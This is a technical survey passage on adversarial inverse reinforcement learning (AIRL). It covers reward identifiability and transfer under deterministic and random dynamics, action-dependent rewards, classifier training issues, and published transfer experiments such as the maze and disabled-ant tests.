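### Why the reward term must not see the action

Fu and colleagues first write the reward term as g(s,a) and then restrict it to g(s) for transfer. The restriction is essential to the proof. Without it, and with deterministic dynamics, the reward term can be any member of the family of rewards that Cao and colleagues derived, with h in the place of v:

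g(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) − γh(s') + h(s)

where s' is the state that a leads to. Every h produces a perfect fit. The choice h = V∗ gives the true reward. The choice h = 0 gives g = log π_E(a|s), in which case the reward term takes up the whole advantage and the shaping term has nothing left to do. Decomposability is no help, because the proof relied on the left side of its equation being the same for all actions in a state, and an action-dependent g removes that constraint. Rawat and Rust describe the result as an entanglement of immediate payoffs with anticipation of the future, since changes in h can offset changes in g.

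A penalty on squares again picks one solution, and in the three-state example it picks a bad one. Suppose g has separate values for the two actions in S, and training selects the smallest sum of squares over all seven numbers. The reward term is then 1.28 higher for action a than for action b, and 0.58 higher for state A than for state B. In the source environment these differences combine to produce the right gap, 1.28 + 0.9 × 0.58 ≈ 1.8. After the swap, action a still has an advantage of 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76, so the agent takes the exit to the bad state 68 per cent of the time. Under the state-only solution with the smallest sum of squares, it takes that exit 14 per cent of the time.

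Fu and colleagues saw the same pattern in small random tasks with 16 states and four actions, where the only reward was 1.0 for acting in one state. With a state-only g, AIRL recovered that reward up to a constant. When g also took the action as input, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage function instead. The transition matrices in these tasks were random, so the theorem does not strictly cover the successful recovery.

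In the continuous control experiments, g was a linear function and h was a two-layer neural network, which left most of the flexibility to the shaping term. For tests of imitation alone, g could depend on the action, since any split of f reproduces the expert in the source environment.

If the expert also cares about its actions, for example about the effort they take, a state-only g cannot represent that preference. econirl lists this as one of two ways identification fails. The other is a g that takes the action as an input.

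## When the dynamics are random or the reward depends on actions

The recovery theorem assumes deterministic dynamics and a true reward that depends only on the state. Many real tasks violate one or both assumptions. Robots slip, other drivers act unpredictably, and people care about effort and price as well as where they end up.

### One number for two outcomes

Suppose the transitions in the three-state example are random. Action a leads to A 80 per cent of the time and to B otherwise, while b leads to B 80 per cent of the time and to A otherwise. The rewards are still 0, +1 and −1. The gap between the two Q-values in S falls from 1.8 to 1.08, and the soft-optimal expert takes a about 75 per cent of the time.

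At equilibrium, f should equal log π_E(a|s), which depends only on the state and action. But AIRL's f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) depends on the next state. For f to be the same for both outcomes of a, h(A) must equal h(B). Then f is also the same for a and b, although the two values should differ by 1.08, so no choice of g and h produces the ideal f. The table compares the ideal f with the f computed from the true reward and the true value function.

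| Transition | Probability, given the action | Ideal f | f with g = r and h = V∗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, a, to A | 0.8 | −0.29 | 0.07 |
| S, a, to B | 0.2 | −0.29 | −1.73 |
| S, b, to A | 0.2 | −1.37 | 0.07 |
| S, b, to B | 0.8 | −1.37 | −1.73 |

Fu and colleagues suggest viewing f in random environments as a "single-sample estimate" of the advantage. Averaging f over next states supports this view. For action a, the average is 0.8 × 0.07 − 0.2 × 1.73 ≈ −0.29. This is enough for planning, because planning with a reward on (s, a, s') is equivalent to planning with its average over next states, as *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes.

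It is not enough for the classifier, because logistic regression penalises each transition separately. Suppose the agent already behaves as the expert does, so that D should be one half everywhere. With the values in the last column, D is 0.59 when a leads to A and 0.19 when it leads to B. The classifier would rate transitions to A as more likely to come from the expert, although the agent and the expert reach A equally often. Training reduces this penalty by moving h(A) and h(B) closer together.

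We can find where this ends by looking for a point where the classifier fits as well as its form allows and the agent is soft-optimal for the resulting f. This example has one such point, where the agent takes action a 63 per cent of the time instead of 75, and the recovered reward of A exceeds that of B by 0.96 instead of 2. So AIRL neither imitates the expert exactly nor recovers the reward here, even with unlimited data.

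### Averaging the shaping term

The obvious repair is to average h over next states before the classifier uses it:

f(s,a) = g + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) h(s') − h(s)

In the example, this form fits the expert exactly, and doing so requires h(A) − h(B) = 2, which is the correct difference between the rewards of A and B. However, the classifier now needs the transition probabilities, which AIRL otherwise does not have to estimate.

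Zhan and colleagues learn the transition dynamics with an ensemble of neural networks, each predicting a Gaussian distribution over next states. They update the ensemble alongside the classifier and the agent, and the agent also trains on artificial transitions that the ensemble generates.

Errors in the transition model pass into the reward. If the model in the example put the probabilities at 90 and 10 per cent instead of 80 and 20, the fitted difference between A and B would be 1.5. Zhan and colleagues bound such errors in general. If the learned probabilities are within ε of the true ones in total variation distance (the share of probability that would have to move), and no reward is larger than R_max in size, then for each reward that explains the expert under the true dynamics there is one that explains it under the learned dynamics and differs by at most

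(γ/(1 − γ)) |S| ε R_max

A second bound, on the difference in value between the resulting optimal policies, also shrinks in proportion to ε. Both bounds are very loose. With γ = 0.9, three states, rewards between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the reward bound is 2.7 and the value bound is 66, although values in such a task can differ by at most 20 without the entropy bonus. The proofs also assume an expert who maximises return without that bonus, whereas the algorithm assumes a soft-optimal one. The first bound guarantees only that a nearby reward exists among those that fit, not that training will find it.

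Zhan and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, adding random noise with standard deviation 0.5 at each step. The table gives the best scores for two of their five tasks.

| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | AIRL | Averaged shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 10 | 1,567 | 464 | 889 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,000 | 1,114 | 709 | 1,163 |
| Walker | 10 | 3,109 | 1,171 | 2,509 |
| Walker | 1,000 | 3,269 | 3,051 | 3,498 |

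AIRL also had ten times as many steps in the environment. On two Atari games with built-in randomness, the new method scored 323 and 14,400, compared with 148 and 1,200 for a version of AIRL adapted to images. The averaging explains only part of the gain. Zhan and colleagues removed components one at a time and found that the artificial training data also contributed, especially when learning from few steps. Where the dynamics were deterministic, the learned model could hurt performance. On the noiseless half-cheetah, the method scored 6,510, twice AIRL's score but well below the 10,102 of a competitor that uses no transition model. Zhan and colleagues suspect that their networks failed to capture the more complicated dynamics.

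These tests all measure imitation in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. They provide little evidence about the recovered reward, particularly since Zhan and colleagues let the reward term g depend on the action. A classifier that averages h then fits equally well for every choice of h, because g can adjust to compensate.

### Where the general transfer theorem fails

Another theorem by Fu and colleagues, Theorem 5.1, doesn't assume deterministic dynamics or depend on the form of the classifier. It applies when the true reward is a function of state, r(s), the environment satisfies the decomposability condition, and some IRL method has found a state-only reward r'(s) with the expert's optimal policy. Under these conditions, r' is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

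The proof starts correctly. Two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy differ by averaged shaping, so there is a function Δ of the state such that, for every action a,

r'(s) = r(s) + Δ(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) Δ(s')

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the average of Δ over next states must be the same for every action available in s. Fu and colleagues conclude that all the next states of s have the same Δ. That follows if each action leads to a single next state, but not if the dynamics are random, because then only the averages have to be equal.

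Suppose three states have rewards 0, +1 and −1, and every action in every state leads to each of the three with probability one third. Any state can follow any other, so the states are all linked and the decomposability condition holds. But no action is better than another, so the expert would choose uniformly under any state-only reward. The reversed reward (0, −1, +1) meets every requirement of the theorem. An agent trained on it in the original three-state environment, where actions do matter, would go to the state whose true reward is −1 86 per cent of the time.

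Cao and colleagues give an even simpler case, a task with one action, where every transition is possible. They note that Fu and colleagues do not say precisely what role actions play, and that on some readings the condition is too weak for the result to hold.

### What the actions have to distinguish

The equation for r' also tells us what would be enough. Comparing any two actions a and a' in the same state gives

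Σ_s' [T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,a')] Δ(s') = 0

A constant Δ satisfies this because each row of differences sums to zero. For constants to be the only solutions, the differences across all states and pairs of actions must span the space of vectors that sum to zero, which takes |S| − 1 linearly independent differences.

In the uniform example every difference is zero, so the demonstrations don't restrict Δ. Suppose instead that in every state one action leads to the three states with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the other with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The differences are then all multiples of (0.4, −0.4, 0), so they force Δ to be equal in the first two states but leave it free in the third, even though all three are linked.

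The spanning condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If Δ varies between states, so does the error in the reward. Where Δ is largest, Δ(s) minus γ times its average over next states is at least (1 − γ) times the largest Δ. Where Δ is smallest, it is at most (1 − γ) times the smallest, so the error must differ between the two states. This difference will matter in some target environment, such as one where the agent chooses which of the two states to stay in forever.

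Cao and colleagues proved the same condition in different terms. They fix a reference action, subtract its transition matrix from that of every other action, and show that the state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the only vectors that all the difference matrices send to zero are the constant ones. Their Corollary 4 gives two cases where the simpler notion of linked states is enough. The first is deterministic dynamics, where each difference is +1 at one successor and −1 at another, and chains of links generate the remaining differences. The second is when every state offers as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible successors.

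The 80–20 example meets this last requirement, because S has two successors and two actions with different probabilities. The demonstrations are as informative about A and B as they were without randomness, and they still lack only a comparison with S. The shrunken reward that AIRL finds therefore comes from the classifier's form, not from the data.

Fu and colleagues recovered the true reward in random tasks with 16 states and four actions. Such tasks have 48 differences in a 15-dimensional space. If the transition matrices are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the differences almost surely span that space, so the demonstrations would determine the reward up to a constant. It is less clear why a classifier that uses single next states did not shrink the reward. The drawn transitions may have been close to deterministic, or the small-scale implementation may have averaged over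 next states.

### Things the agent cannot influence

Ordinary tasks can fail the requirement that an action make a difference. For example, a warehouse robot might move between aisles while a loading door opens and closes at random. The chance that the door is open next is the same under every action, so any Δ that depends only on the door satisfies all the equations. We can therefore add any reward for an open door, positive or negative, without changing the expert's behaviour. The states can still all be linked, because a single move may end with the door open or closed.

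*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a variable that changes on its own in this way exogenous, and proves that no number of experts can identify the reward of a task that contains one. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent never controls the variable. But if the target environment gives the robot a switch for the door, a robot trained on the recovered reward might hold the door open or shut even if the expert's reward gives no reason to.

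Fu and colleagues' suggestion of adding a self-transition to every state still works with random dynamics, provided that the agent keeps returning to all states. If the agent can stay put with certainty, comparing any other action with staying shows that Δ(s) equals the average of Δ over that action's successors. Where Δ is largest, all successors must therefore have the same value, and so must their successors, and so on until every state is covered, so Δ is constant. Waiting does not help the warehouse robot, though, because the door keeps moving while it waits.

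The condition is hard to check on real data because the estimated probabilities for two identical actions almost never agree exactly. In the uniform example with 1,000 samples of each action in each state, the estimates would typically differ by about 0.02, which is enough for the differences to span the whole space by accident. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that rank is very sensitive to small perturbations when it checks a related condition on estimated matrices. It is more useful to measure how far the matrix of differences is from losing rank. Cao and colleagues recommend the ratio of its largest to its second-smallest singular value (singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions), because the smallest is always zero. When the ratio is large, small errors in the estimated policy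 become large errors in the reward.

### A rank condition and an argument from random matrices

The requirement that P − I have rank |S| − 1, where P is the state-to-state transition matrix under the expert's policy, returns in a later paper from the same group. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as necessary and sufficient for a transferable reward. Their proof averages the equation for r' over the expert's actions and writes the result as

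(γP − I) f = b

where b is the error in the recovered reward and f is, up to sign, the function Δ above. As in the group's earlier paper, the proof then sets b to zero, although it is supposed to establish that b is constant. For any γ below 1, the matrix γP − I is invertible, so every possible error b has an f that solves the averaged equation. The equation by itself therefore rules out nothing.

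In the uniform example, every entry of P is one third, and P − I has rank 2, the highest possible for three states. The condition holds, yet every state-only reward fits the expert. Adding Δ = (0, −2, 2) to the true reward (0, 1, −1) gives (0, −1, 1).

The condition is sufficient in one special case, when the expert can stay put with certainty in every state. The demonstrations then imply that Δ equals its average over next states, and if the rank is |S| − 1, only a constant Δ satisfies this. Without a stay action, the equality does not follow from the demonstrations.

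Zhang and colleagues argue that the rank condition nearly always holds in large environments. Because P is usually unknown, they treat it as random. Each row is a set of independent exponential variables divided by their sum, which makes every possible row equally likely. They prove that, with high probability, one singular value of P − I is zero and all the others are within roughly |S|^(−1/4) of 1. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states matched this result. They extend the result to environments with a limited number of obstacles, which set some entries of P to zero. In their maze simulation, however, the singular values moved away from 1 as the barrier grew wider.

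The mathematics may well be right, but it describes environments in which inverse reinforcement learning would struggle. The singular values are close to 1 because a large matrix of this kind is close to the uniform one, for which P − I has singular values of exactly 0 and 1. If each action's transitions are random in this way, the actions hardly differ. With 2,500 states whose values have a standard deviation of 1, and γ = 0.9, the Q-values of two actions typically differ by about 0.025, so a soft-optimal expert takes the better action 50.6 per cent of the time. An observer would need around 6,000 visits to a state before the sampling error was as small as this 0.6-point preference.

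Physical environments are different, because an agent can usually reach only nearby states in one step, so almost every entry of P is zero. For an agent that moves left or right with equal probability around a ring of 900 cells, the smallest non-zero singular value of P − I is about 0.00002, far below 1. The ring still passes the rank test, but it fails the decomposability condition for the same reason as the checkerboard grid. Zhang and colleagues infer from their analysis that the reinforcement learning algorithm used inside AIRL causes poor transfer, not AIRL's design. The rank condition does not support that inference, whether or not their choice of algorithm is a good one.

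### Rewards that depend on the action

The other premise is that the expert's reward depends only on states. With a state-only g, the classifier can attribute a preference between actions only to the states they lead to, and this attribution is sometimes wrong even when it fits the expert's behavior perfectly.

Suppose that action a in the deterministic three-state example carries an effort penalty of 2.7. Reaching A is still worth 1.8 more than reaching B, but a is now worse than b by 0.9, and the expert takes b 71 per cent of the time. AIRL with a state-only g can reproduce these choices exactly by setting h(B) − h(A) = 1, which makes the reward of B one point higher than that of A. If the exits are then swapped so that a leads to B, an expert with the true reward would take b 99 per cent of the time, because b has no penalty and leads to the better state. But 71 per cent of the time, an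 agent trained on the recovered reward would take a, incurring the penalty to reach the worse state.

The failure is at least visible when two actions lead to the same next state. If paying by card and paying in cash do so, a state-only model has to predict that customers use both equally. *Identification Boundary*, part of the econirl package's documentation, warns that when payoffs depend on actions, the learned policy similarly collapses towards uniform choice however long training runs. In its test case, all eight numerical checks failed, and the total variation distance between the learned and correct policies was 0.40.

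The page's rule of thumb is that the reward almost certainly has the wrong inputs if the distance is still above 0.10 after 200 rounds and the classifier's loss settles above log 2. The loss condition works because log 2 ≈ 0.69 is the average loss when D is one half everywhere, which an ordinary classifier can always reach by ignoring its input. AIRL's classifier has log π(a|s) built in, so it needs an f that cancels this term, and a loss stuck above log 2 means that no such f is available. Random dynamics can produce the same symptom, as in the 80–20 example. The test also misses the example with the penalized action a, because the fit there is perfect.

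Cao and colleagues give an exact criterion. A state-only reward can explain a policy if and only if some function v of the state satisfies, for every state and every pair of actions,

λ [log π(a|s) − log π(a'|s)] = γ Σ_s' [T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,a')] v(s')

This test can detect more when there are more actions. A task with 16 states and four actions has 48 independent equations for 15 relevant unknowns, so an action-dependent reward would nearly always violate some of them. With two actions per state, there are only 16 equations for the same 15 unknowns, and a wrong explanation can easily pass. If no exact solution exists, Cao and colleagues suggest the least-squares solution, which makes the recovered reward depend on the action as little as possible.

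Choices between two options and rewards that depend on the choice are both common in economics. econirl lists entering or leaving a market, choosing a product and investing in equipment as examples. The standard textbook case is John Rust's model of a manager deciding whether to keep or replace a bus's engine. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) treats the cost of a new engine as the known payoff of the action "replace" and uses it as an anchor to estimate the other payoffs.

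A state-only reward would be badly wrong here, but the fit would not reveal the error. Suppose mileage rises by one unit whenever the manager keeps the engine and returns to zero after a replacement, with no upper limit. At mileage m, the two actions lead to m + 1 and to 0, so the choice probabilities at m determine h(m + 1) − h(0). Each state adds one equation and one new unknown, so a state-only reward can fit any pattern of replacement. It would account for the manager's reluctance to buy an engine by making a new engine less attractive than it is. If engines became cheaper, an agent trained on that reward would still replace them too rarely, because the reward has no price term to update.

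Penalties on actions are also common in control engineering. The linear-quadratic problem, which Cao and colleagues analyse as a continuous example, has a reward with a squared term in the action. In Fu and colleagues' imitation tests, restricting g to the state made little difference on a simulated swimmer (136 against 139) but halved the score on the half-cheetah, from 1,840 to 892, where the expert scored 1,811. Action penalties may explain the drop, but the restricted classifier may also have been harder to train.

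Letting g depend on the action removes the misfit, but shaping can then move between g and h again. econirl therefore advises against simply switching the input or training for longer, and points to methods that make further assumptions about the reward.

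## How a trained classifier departs from the ideal one

The recovery theorem assumes that f equals log π_E on every possible transition. A real training run stops when the agent is only close to the expert, uses a limited number of demonstrations, and fits g and h with functions of limited flexibility. Each of these adds error to the reward term, and an agent can imitate the expert well even when the reward is badly wrong.

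### When the agent is only close to the expert

Before equilibrium, the best f also contains the occupancy term, log (d_E(s)/d_π(s)), which compares how often the expert and the agent visit a state. This term depends only on the state. Restricting g to the state keeps action-dependent shaping out of the reward, but it gives no protection here. If the other premises of the recovery theorem hold, the classifier fits perfectly with h = V∗ and

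g(s) = r(s) + log (d_E(s)/d_π(s))

up to the usual constant. The extra term is not shaping in general, so it can change the optimal policy.

In the three-state example, the uniform agent produces an f of 0.54 in A and −1.26 in B, whereas both values are zero at equilibrium. This adds 1.8 to the true reward difference of 2 between A and B. The table gives the recovered difference for several agents. The last column shows how a new soft-optimal agent trained on the resulting f behaves in the original environment. After the exits are swapped, it takes the correct exit with the same probability.

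| Probability that the agent takes a | Recovered g(A) − g(B) | New agent takes a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.80 | 0.97 |
| 0.858 (the expert's) | 2.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 1.60 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | −0.80 | 0.33 |

An agent that takes action a 90 per cent of the time is a good imitator by most standards, but the recovered difference is 20 per cent too small. At 99 per cent, the recovered reward of B exceeds that of A, and a new agent would prefer the bad state. An agent can easily become this consistent if its optimiser leaves out the entropy bonus.

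These numbers also show why AIRL should change the policy gradually. If the agent starts uniform, the classifier is ideal in every round and the agent then optimises f completely, the probability of a goes to 97 per cent, then 58, then 96, and is still 76 after ten rounds. Each round overshoots the expert and removes only a tenth of the error in the log-odds. Moving the agent's log-odds only halfway towards the new optimum would remove 95 per cent of the error per round.

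*Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) argues that adversarial training alone does not guarantee that f agrees with the true reward, and that a policy that does well under f may do badly under the original reward. In the source environment, an occupancy term in f can cause this mismatch in performance, but pure potential-based shaping cannot. The proposed method adds a supervised loss, weighted by β, to the classifier's loss, weighted by 1 − β.

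### Rewards that forget

An agent trained from scratch on the finished reward behaves badly at first, and the classifier may not have been trained on bad behaviour recently. For example, an untrained walking robot falls over in early rounds, and the classifier learns low values of f for the fallen positions. Later the robot stops falling, so these positions disappear from the training data, and nothing keeps f low for them as further updates change the network's weights. Fu and colleagues write that the reward can "forget" the signal it gave to an earlier policy, which makes the final reward hard to optimise from scratch.

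Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, compare this with catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills when they train on new data. They argue that each classifier gives roughly correct rewards only to policies close to the one it trained against. The last classifier trained against a near-expert policy, so it may give a random policy the wrong rewards.

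Forgetting is a defect of finite training, since a new agent could learn from the ideal equilibrium f in the source environment.

*f-IRL* tests each recovered reward directly by training a new agent on it from scratch. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the agent trained on AIRL's reward reached −0.03 of the expert's return, against 0.96 for maximum entropy IRL. But AIRL's own agent had reached only 0.19 of the expert's return on that task, and about zero on the other three tasks. The reward was probably poor before any forgetting, so the test gives little evidence about forgetting.

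### Old negatives

Fu and colleagues' remedy is to keep the agent's transitions from the previous 20 iterations and use them as negatives, meaning examples of the non-expert class. They claim only that this helps somewhat. It also conflicts with the structure of the discriminator, which fills in the action probabilities of a single policy π, whereas the negatives now come from a mixture of policies. If d_mix and π_mix are the occupancy and action probabilities of the mixture, the best f becomes

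f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log (d_E(s)/d_mix(s)) + log π(a|s) − log π_mix(a|s)

The last two terms cancel only if the current agent acts like the mixture. Suppose the agent already matches the expert, but half of the negatives come from the uniform agent. The mixture then takes action a 68 per cent of the time. The gap in f between a and b becomes 2.85 instead of 1.8, and the recovered difference between A and B becomes 4.2 instead of 2. Training on this f would move a perfect imitator away from the expert, until it took a 98 per cent of the time. Using the mixture's probabilities instead of the agent's would lower the recovered difference to 3.05, and the remaining error would come from the occupancy term.

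The window limits the damage because once the agent has stayed close to the expert for 20 iterations, all the negatives are near-expert and the mismatch is small. By then, however, the early failures have also left the window, so they no longer protect against forgetting. Luo and colleagues instead use an ensemble of past classifiers as the reward, which keeps the early signals but also the early occupancy terms. For example, averaging the uniform agent's f with the equilibrium f would give a difference of 2.9 between A and B.

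Researchers who want only imitation can save environment steps by keeping old data. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, draw negatives from a replay buffer, which stores all the agent's past transitions, and cut the number of steps by an average factor of 10. In principle, they should reweight the old transitions to represent the current policy, but they found the weights hard to estimate and report that the method works well without them.

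In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten control tasks with randomly chosen settings. The largest buffers for negative examples worked best. AIRL's log π term significantly hurt performance, mainly with an optimiser that learns from old data. The mismatch above would produce this pattern, but the study did not isolate the cause.

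imitation's *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, the library's documentation page, describes the opposite default from Fu and colleagues' choice. The buffer holds only the most recent batch of agent transitions, and the classifier gets two updates per round. This avoids the mismatch but does nothing about forgetting, so anyone who intends to reuse the reward may want to enlarge the buffer.

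### States that neither side visits

Demonstrations do not determine rewards in states the expert never visits. The agent's own transitions fill part of this gap during training, but in states that neither the expert nor the agent visits, the values of f, g and h depend on how the network extrapolates.

In Fu and colleagues' maze, for example, the agent has to go around the right side of the wall after the change. Training data from that side could only have come from early agents wandering there, and the 20-iteration window eventually discards those data.

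The new agent also tends to find the network's largest overestimates, because it searches for high rewards. Suppose a target environment gives access to ten rooms that nobody visited in the source environment. Their true reward is 0, and the network's errors there are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten learned rewards will average about 1.5, which is more than the true reward of the good state A, and an agent that can choose among the rooms will settle in that one.

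Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the conditions guaranteeing transfer when the expert's policy is fully known do not guarantee it when the observer has only limited demonstrations.

### What the reward term is able to hold

Fu and colleagues stored g as a table with one value per state in their small random tasks. For continuous control they used a linear g, which adds an assumption about the reward that can determine which solution the classifier finds.

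If the three states lie on a line, with B at −1, S at 0 and A at +1, and g is a linear function of position, then g must give S the average of the rewards in A and B. This rules out the reward (−0.9, 2, 0) for S, A and B, which fits the demonstrations perfectly when g is a table. The only solutions left are the true reward (0, 1, −1) and the same reward plus a constant, so the linear form resolves an ambiguity left by the failure of the decomposability condition.

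It does so correctly only because the true reward happens to be linear. If the true reward of B were −0.5, the classifier would still fit perfectly, but g would be about (0.12, 0.87, −0.63). This would raise S by 0.25 relative to the other two states, and the error would not show up in the classifier's loss.

Restricting g to be linear does not remove every ambiguity either. For the mass moving on a line, the spurious reward v − 0.1x is linear in position and velocity, so the restriction does not rule it out. A linear g also cannot represent a reward that peaks at a goal in the middle of a maze, unless one of its inputs already measures something like the distance to the goal.

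A more flexible network can represent more rewards, but it can also reproduce every irregularity in the occupancy term. Orsini and colleagues found that even including the shaping term hardly affected imitation performance, so imitation results do not settle how flexible the network should be.

### Classifiers that are too accurate or too weak

With few demonstrations, a network can memorise the expert's transitions. Orsini and colleagues used 11 demonstrations per task and kept every twentieth step, which leaves 550 examples if each run has 1,000 steps. If the classifier memorises them, the reward measures similarity to the recording, because f is high for the recorded states and low for everything else, including equally good states that the expert would have visited in a longer recording.

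*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) reports the extreme case in adversarial motion priors, a related method that trains simulated characters to imitate recorded movement. Early in training, the classifier separates recorded transitions from the agent's perfectly and gives every agent transition a score of 0, so the scores don't indicate which of the agent's failures are closer to success. When the experimenters paused the policy's training and kept training the classifier, its outputs still varied widely, although the behaviour it was scoring had not changed.

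The usual remedy is regularisation, which limits how sharply the classifier's output can change. Kostrikov and colleagues penalise steep gradients. Orsini and colleagues found that spectral normalisation, which bounds how much each layer can stretch its input, worked best overall, though dropout and weight decay came close. Regularisation mattered mainly on the harder tasks and with human demonstrations. Without it, the best learning rate for the classifier was roughly 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's.

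These scores measure imitation, so they do not show which settings recover the best reward. A regulariser may make the recovered reward worse, because it also flattens f. If it held the gap between a and b to 0.9, with f still zero in A and B, a soft-optimal agent would take a only 71 per cent of the time.

Clipping has a similar effect. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies adversarial IRL to text and gives each token (a word or part of a word) a reward. To stabilise training, the method stores positive and negative examples across iterations, updates the classifier several times per policy update and clips each token's reward to a fixed range. In the three-state example, clipping the equilibrium *f* to between −1 and 1 would raise *b* from −1.95 to −1, and the new agent would take *a* 70 per cent of the time.

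A classifier can also fail by being too weak, which is harder to notice because its loss then resembles the loss at equilibrium. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) ran GAIL with a shaped reward network on a robotic version of the board game Klask. The loss settled near 0.68, just below the log 2 ≈ 0.69 of guessing, and accuracy was 55 to 60 per cent. Yet the agent played badly, drifting passively towards the centre. It commanded the maximum speed of 1.0 m/s on 99.65 per cent of steps, while the expert stayed within 0.2 m/s. A near-ideal classifier with access to the raw commands could have told the agent from the expert almost every time.

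Sohm and colleagues also varied the distance between the player's peg and the ball, with everything else held fixed. The logit fell steadily with distance, as it should, but only from 0.09 to 0.00. They caution that the different speed limits confound the result, so the narrow range may not explain the poor play. They had also frozen the classifier whenever its accuracy on the agent's samples exceeded 75 per cent, a common way to keep it from becoming too strong.

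Some work changes the function that computes the agent's reward from the classifier's output. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) searches for such functions automatically, on the grounds that the established ones do not account for stability in practice. Orsini and colleagues found that the logit worked best with demonstrations from trained agents, and −log(1 − D) with human demonstrations. However, only the logit makes the agent maximize f plus an entropy bonus, and AIRL's interpretation of f depends on that objective.

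### When runs can end

Many tasks end when the agent succeeds or fails, for instance when a walking robot falls. A program that stops adding rewards at that point implicitly gives a reward of zero for all later time steps. This helps the agent if the rewards it would otherwise receive are negative and hurts it if they are positive.

Kostrikov and colleagues show the problem with a task in which the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the run ends. GAIL's common reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative. Suppose the agent returns once from state 2 to state 1 before finishing. The best classifier then gives rewards of 0.69 for moving from state 1 to state 2, 1.10 for reaching the goal, and 0 for turning back. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44, so the agent gets more reward by delaying the goal.

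AIRL's logit is usually negative early in training, because the classifier easily recognises an untrained agent. If D is 0.1 on each of the agent's steps, the reward is about −2.2 per step, and surviving for 100 steps gives a return of about −139 with a discount factor of 0.99. Falling over immediately gives a return close to zero. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly learn to finish early for this reason.

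The bias can also make a method look better than it is. On the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by staying upright, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the classifier with a constant output of 0.5. Without using any demonstrations, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning.

Their solution is to add an absorbing state, which the agent enters when a run ends and never leaves, and to let the classifier learn a reward for it. Orsini and colleagues found this crucial in tasks where runs vary in length. Without the absorbing state, −log(1 − D) did much better than the alternatives on these tasks, apparently because it rewards survival, and the advantage disappeared once they added the state. By default, the imitation library raises an error if runs differ in length. According to its documentation, variable lengths leak information about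 the reward and can seriously confound evaluation.

Training on runs of fixed length does not make the recovered g safe to use in a target environment where runs can end, because the theorem leaves an added constant in g undetermined. Suppose g is 0.6 too low everywhere, so that S, A and B have rewards of −0.6, 0.4 and −1.6, and the agent in S can quit for a return of zero. Ignoring the entropy bonus, each round trip from S through A is worth −0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = −0.24, so the agent quits at once, although the trip is worth +0.9 under the true reward.

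Including an absorbing state in the training data would prevent this, provided that chains of common predecessors link it to the other states. The absorbing state's learned reward would then be too low by the same 0.6 per step, which adds up to −6 after quitting. Continuing would be worth about −1.3, so the agent would keep going. The new agent must receive this learned reward after a run ends; otherwise the bias returns.

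## What transfer experiments have found

Because imitation scores are weak evidence about the reward, researchers also run transfer tests, which train a new agent on the learned reward in a changed environment. A transfer test usually has four steps:

1. In a simulated source environment, the experimenters train an expert on a reward they know. They record the expert and hide the reward from the learning method.
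2. The method learns a reward from the recordings, and the experimenters freeze it.
3. They change the environment and train a new policy there, using only the frozen reward.
4. They score the new policy by the true reward.

Two other scores help to interpret the result. An agent trained on the true reward in the target environment, with the same optimiser, indicates what that optimiser can achieve there. A policy copied unchanged from the source environment shows how well one could do without learning a reward.

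### The original tests

Fu and colleagues first ran the test on their small random tasks with 16 states and four actions. After AIRL had learned a reward, they replaced the transition probabilities with new ones and solved the task by soft value iteration, which computes soft Q-values directly. With a state-only g, the new policy performed as well as one trained on the true reward. When g also took the action as input, the policy was only marginally better than choosing actions at random.

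The theory predicts the poor result, since an agent trained on the expert's advantage reproduces the expert's action probabilities. If the new transition probabilities are unrelated to the old ones, the same action in a given state no longer leads where it used to, so the expert's preferences between actions are no better than arbitrary ones.

Fu and colleagues also ran transfer tests in two continuous simulators. One was the point-mass maze with the moving wall. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learns to run forwards, and the experimenters then shrink and disable its two front legs. Arnob (2020) reused both environments in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which reports that the disabled joints have a gear ratio of 1 instead of 150, making them about 150 times harder to move. The intact ant runs sideways, but the disabled ant has to turn to face forwards and crawl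 on its hind legs.

The table gives the mean true return over five runs in the target environments; higher is better. GAN-GCL is Fu and colleagues' implementation of Finn and colleagues' classifier of whole trajectories.

| Method | Inputs to the reward | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | state | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
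| AIRL | state | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL's policy, copied | none | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Agent trained on the true reward | none | −8.45 | 315.5 |

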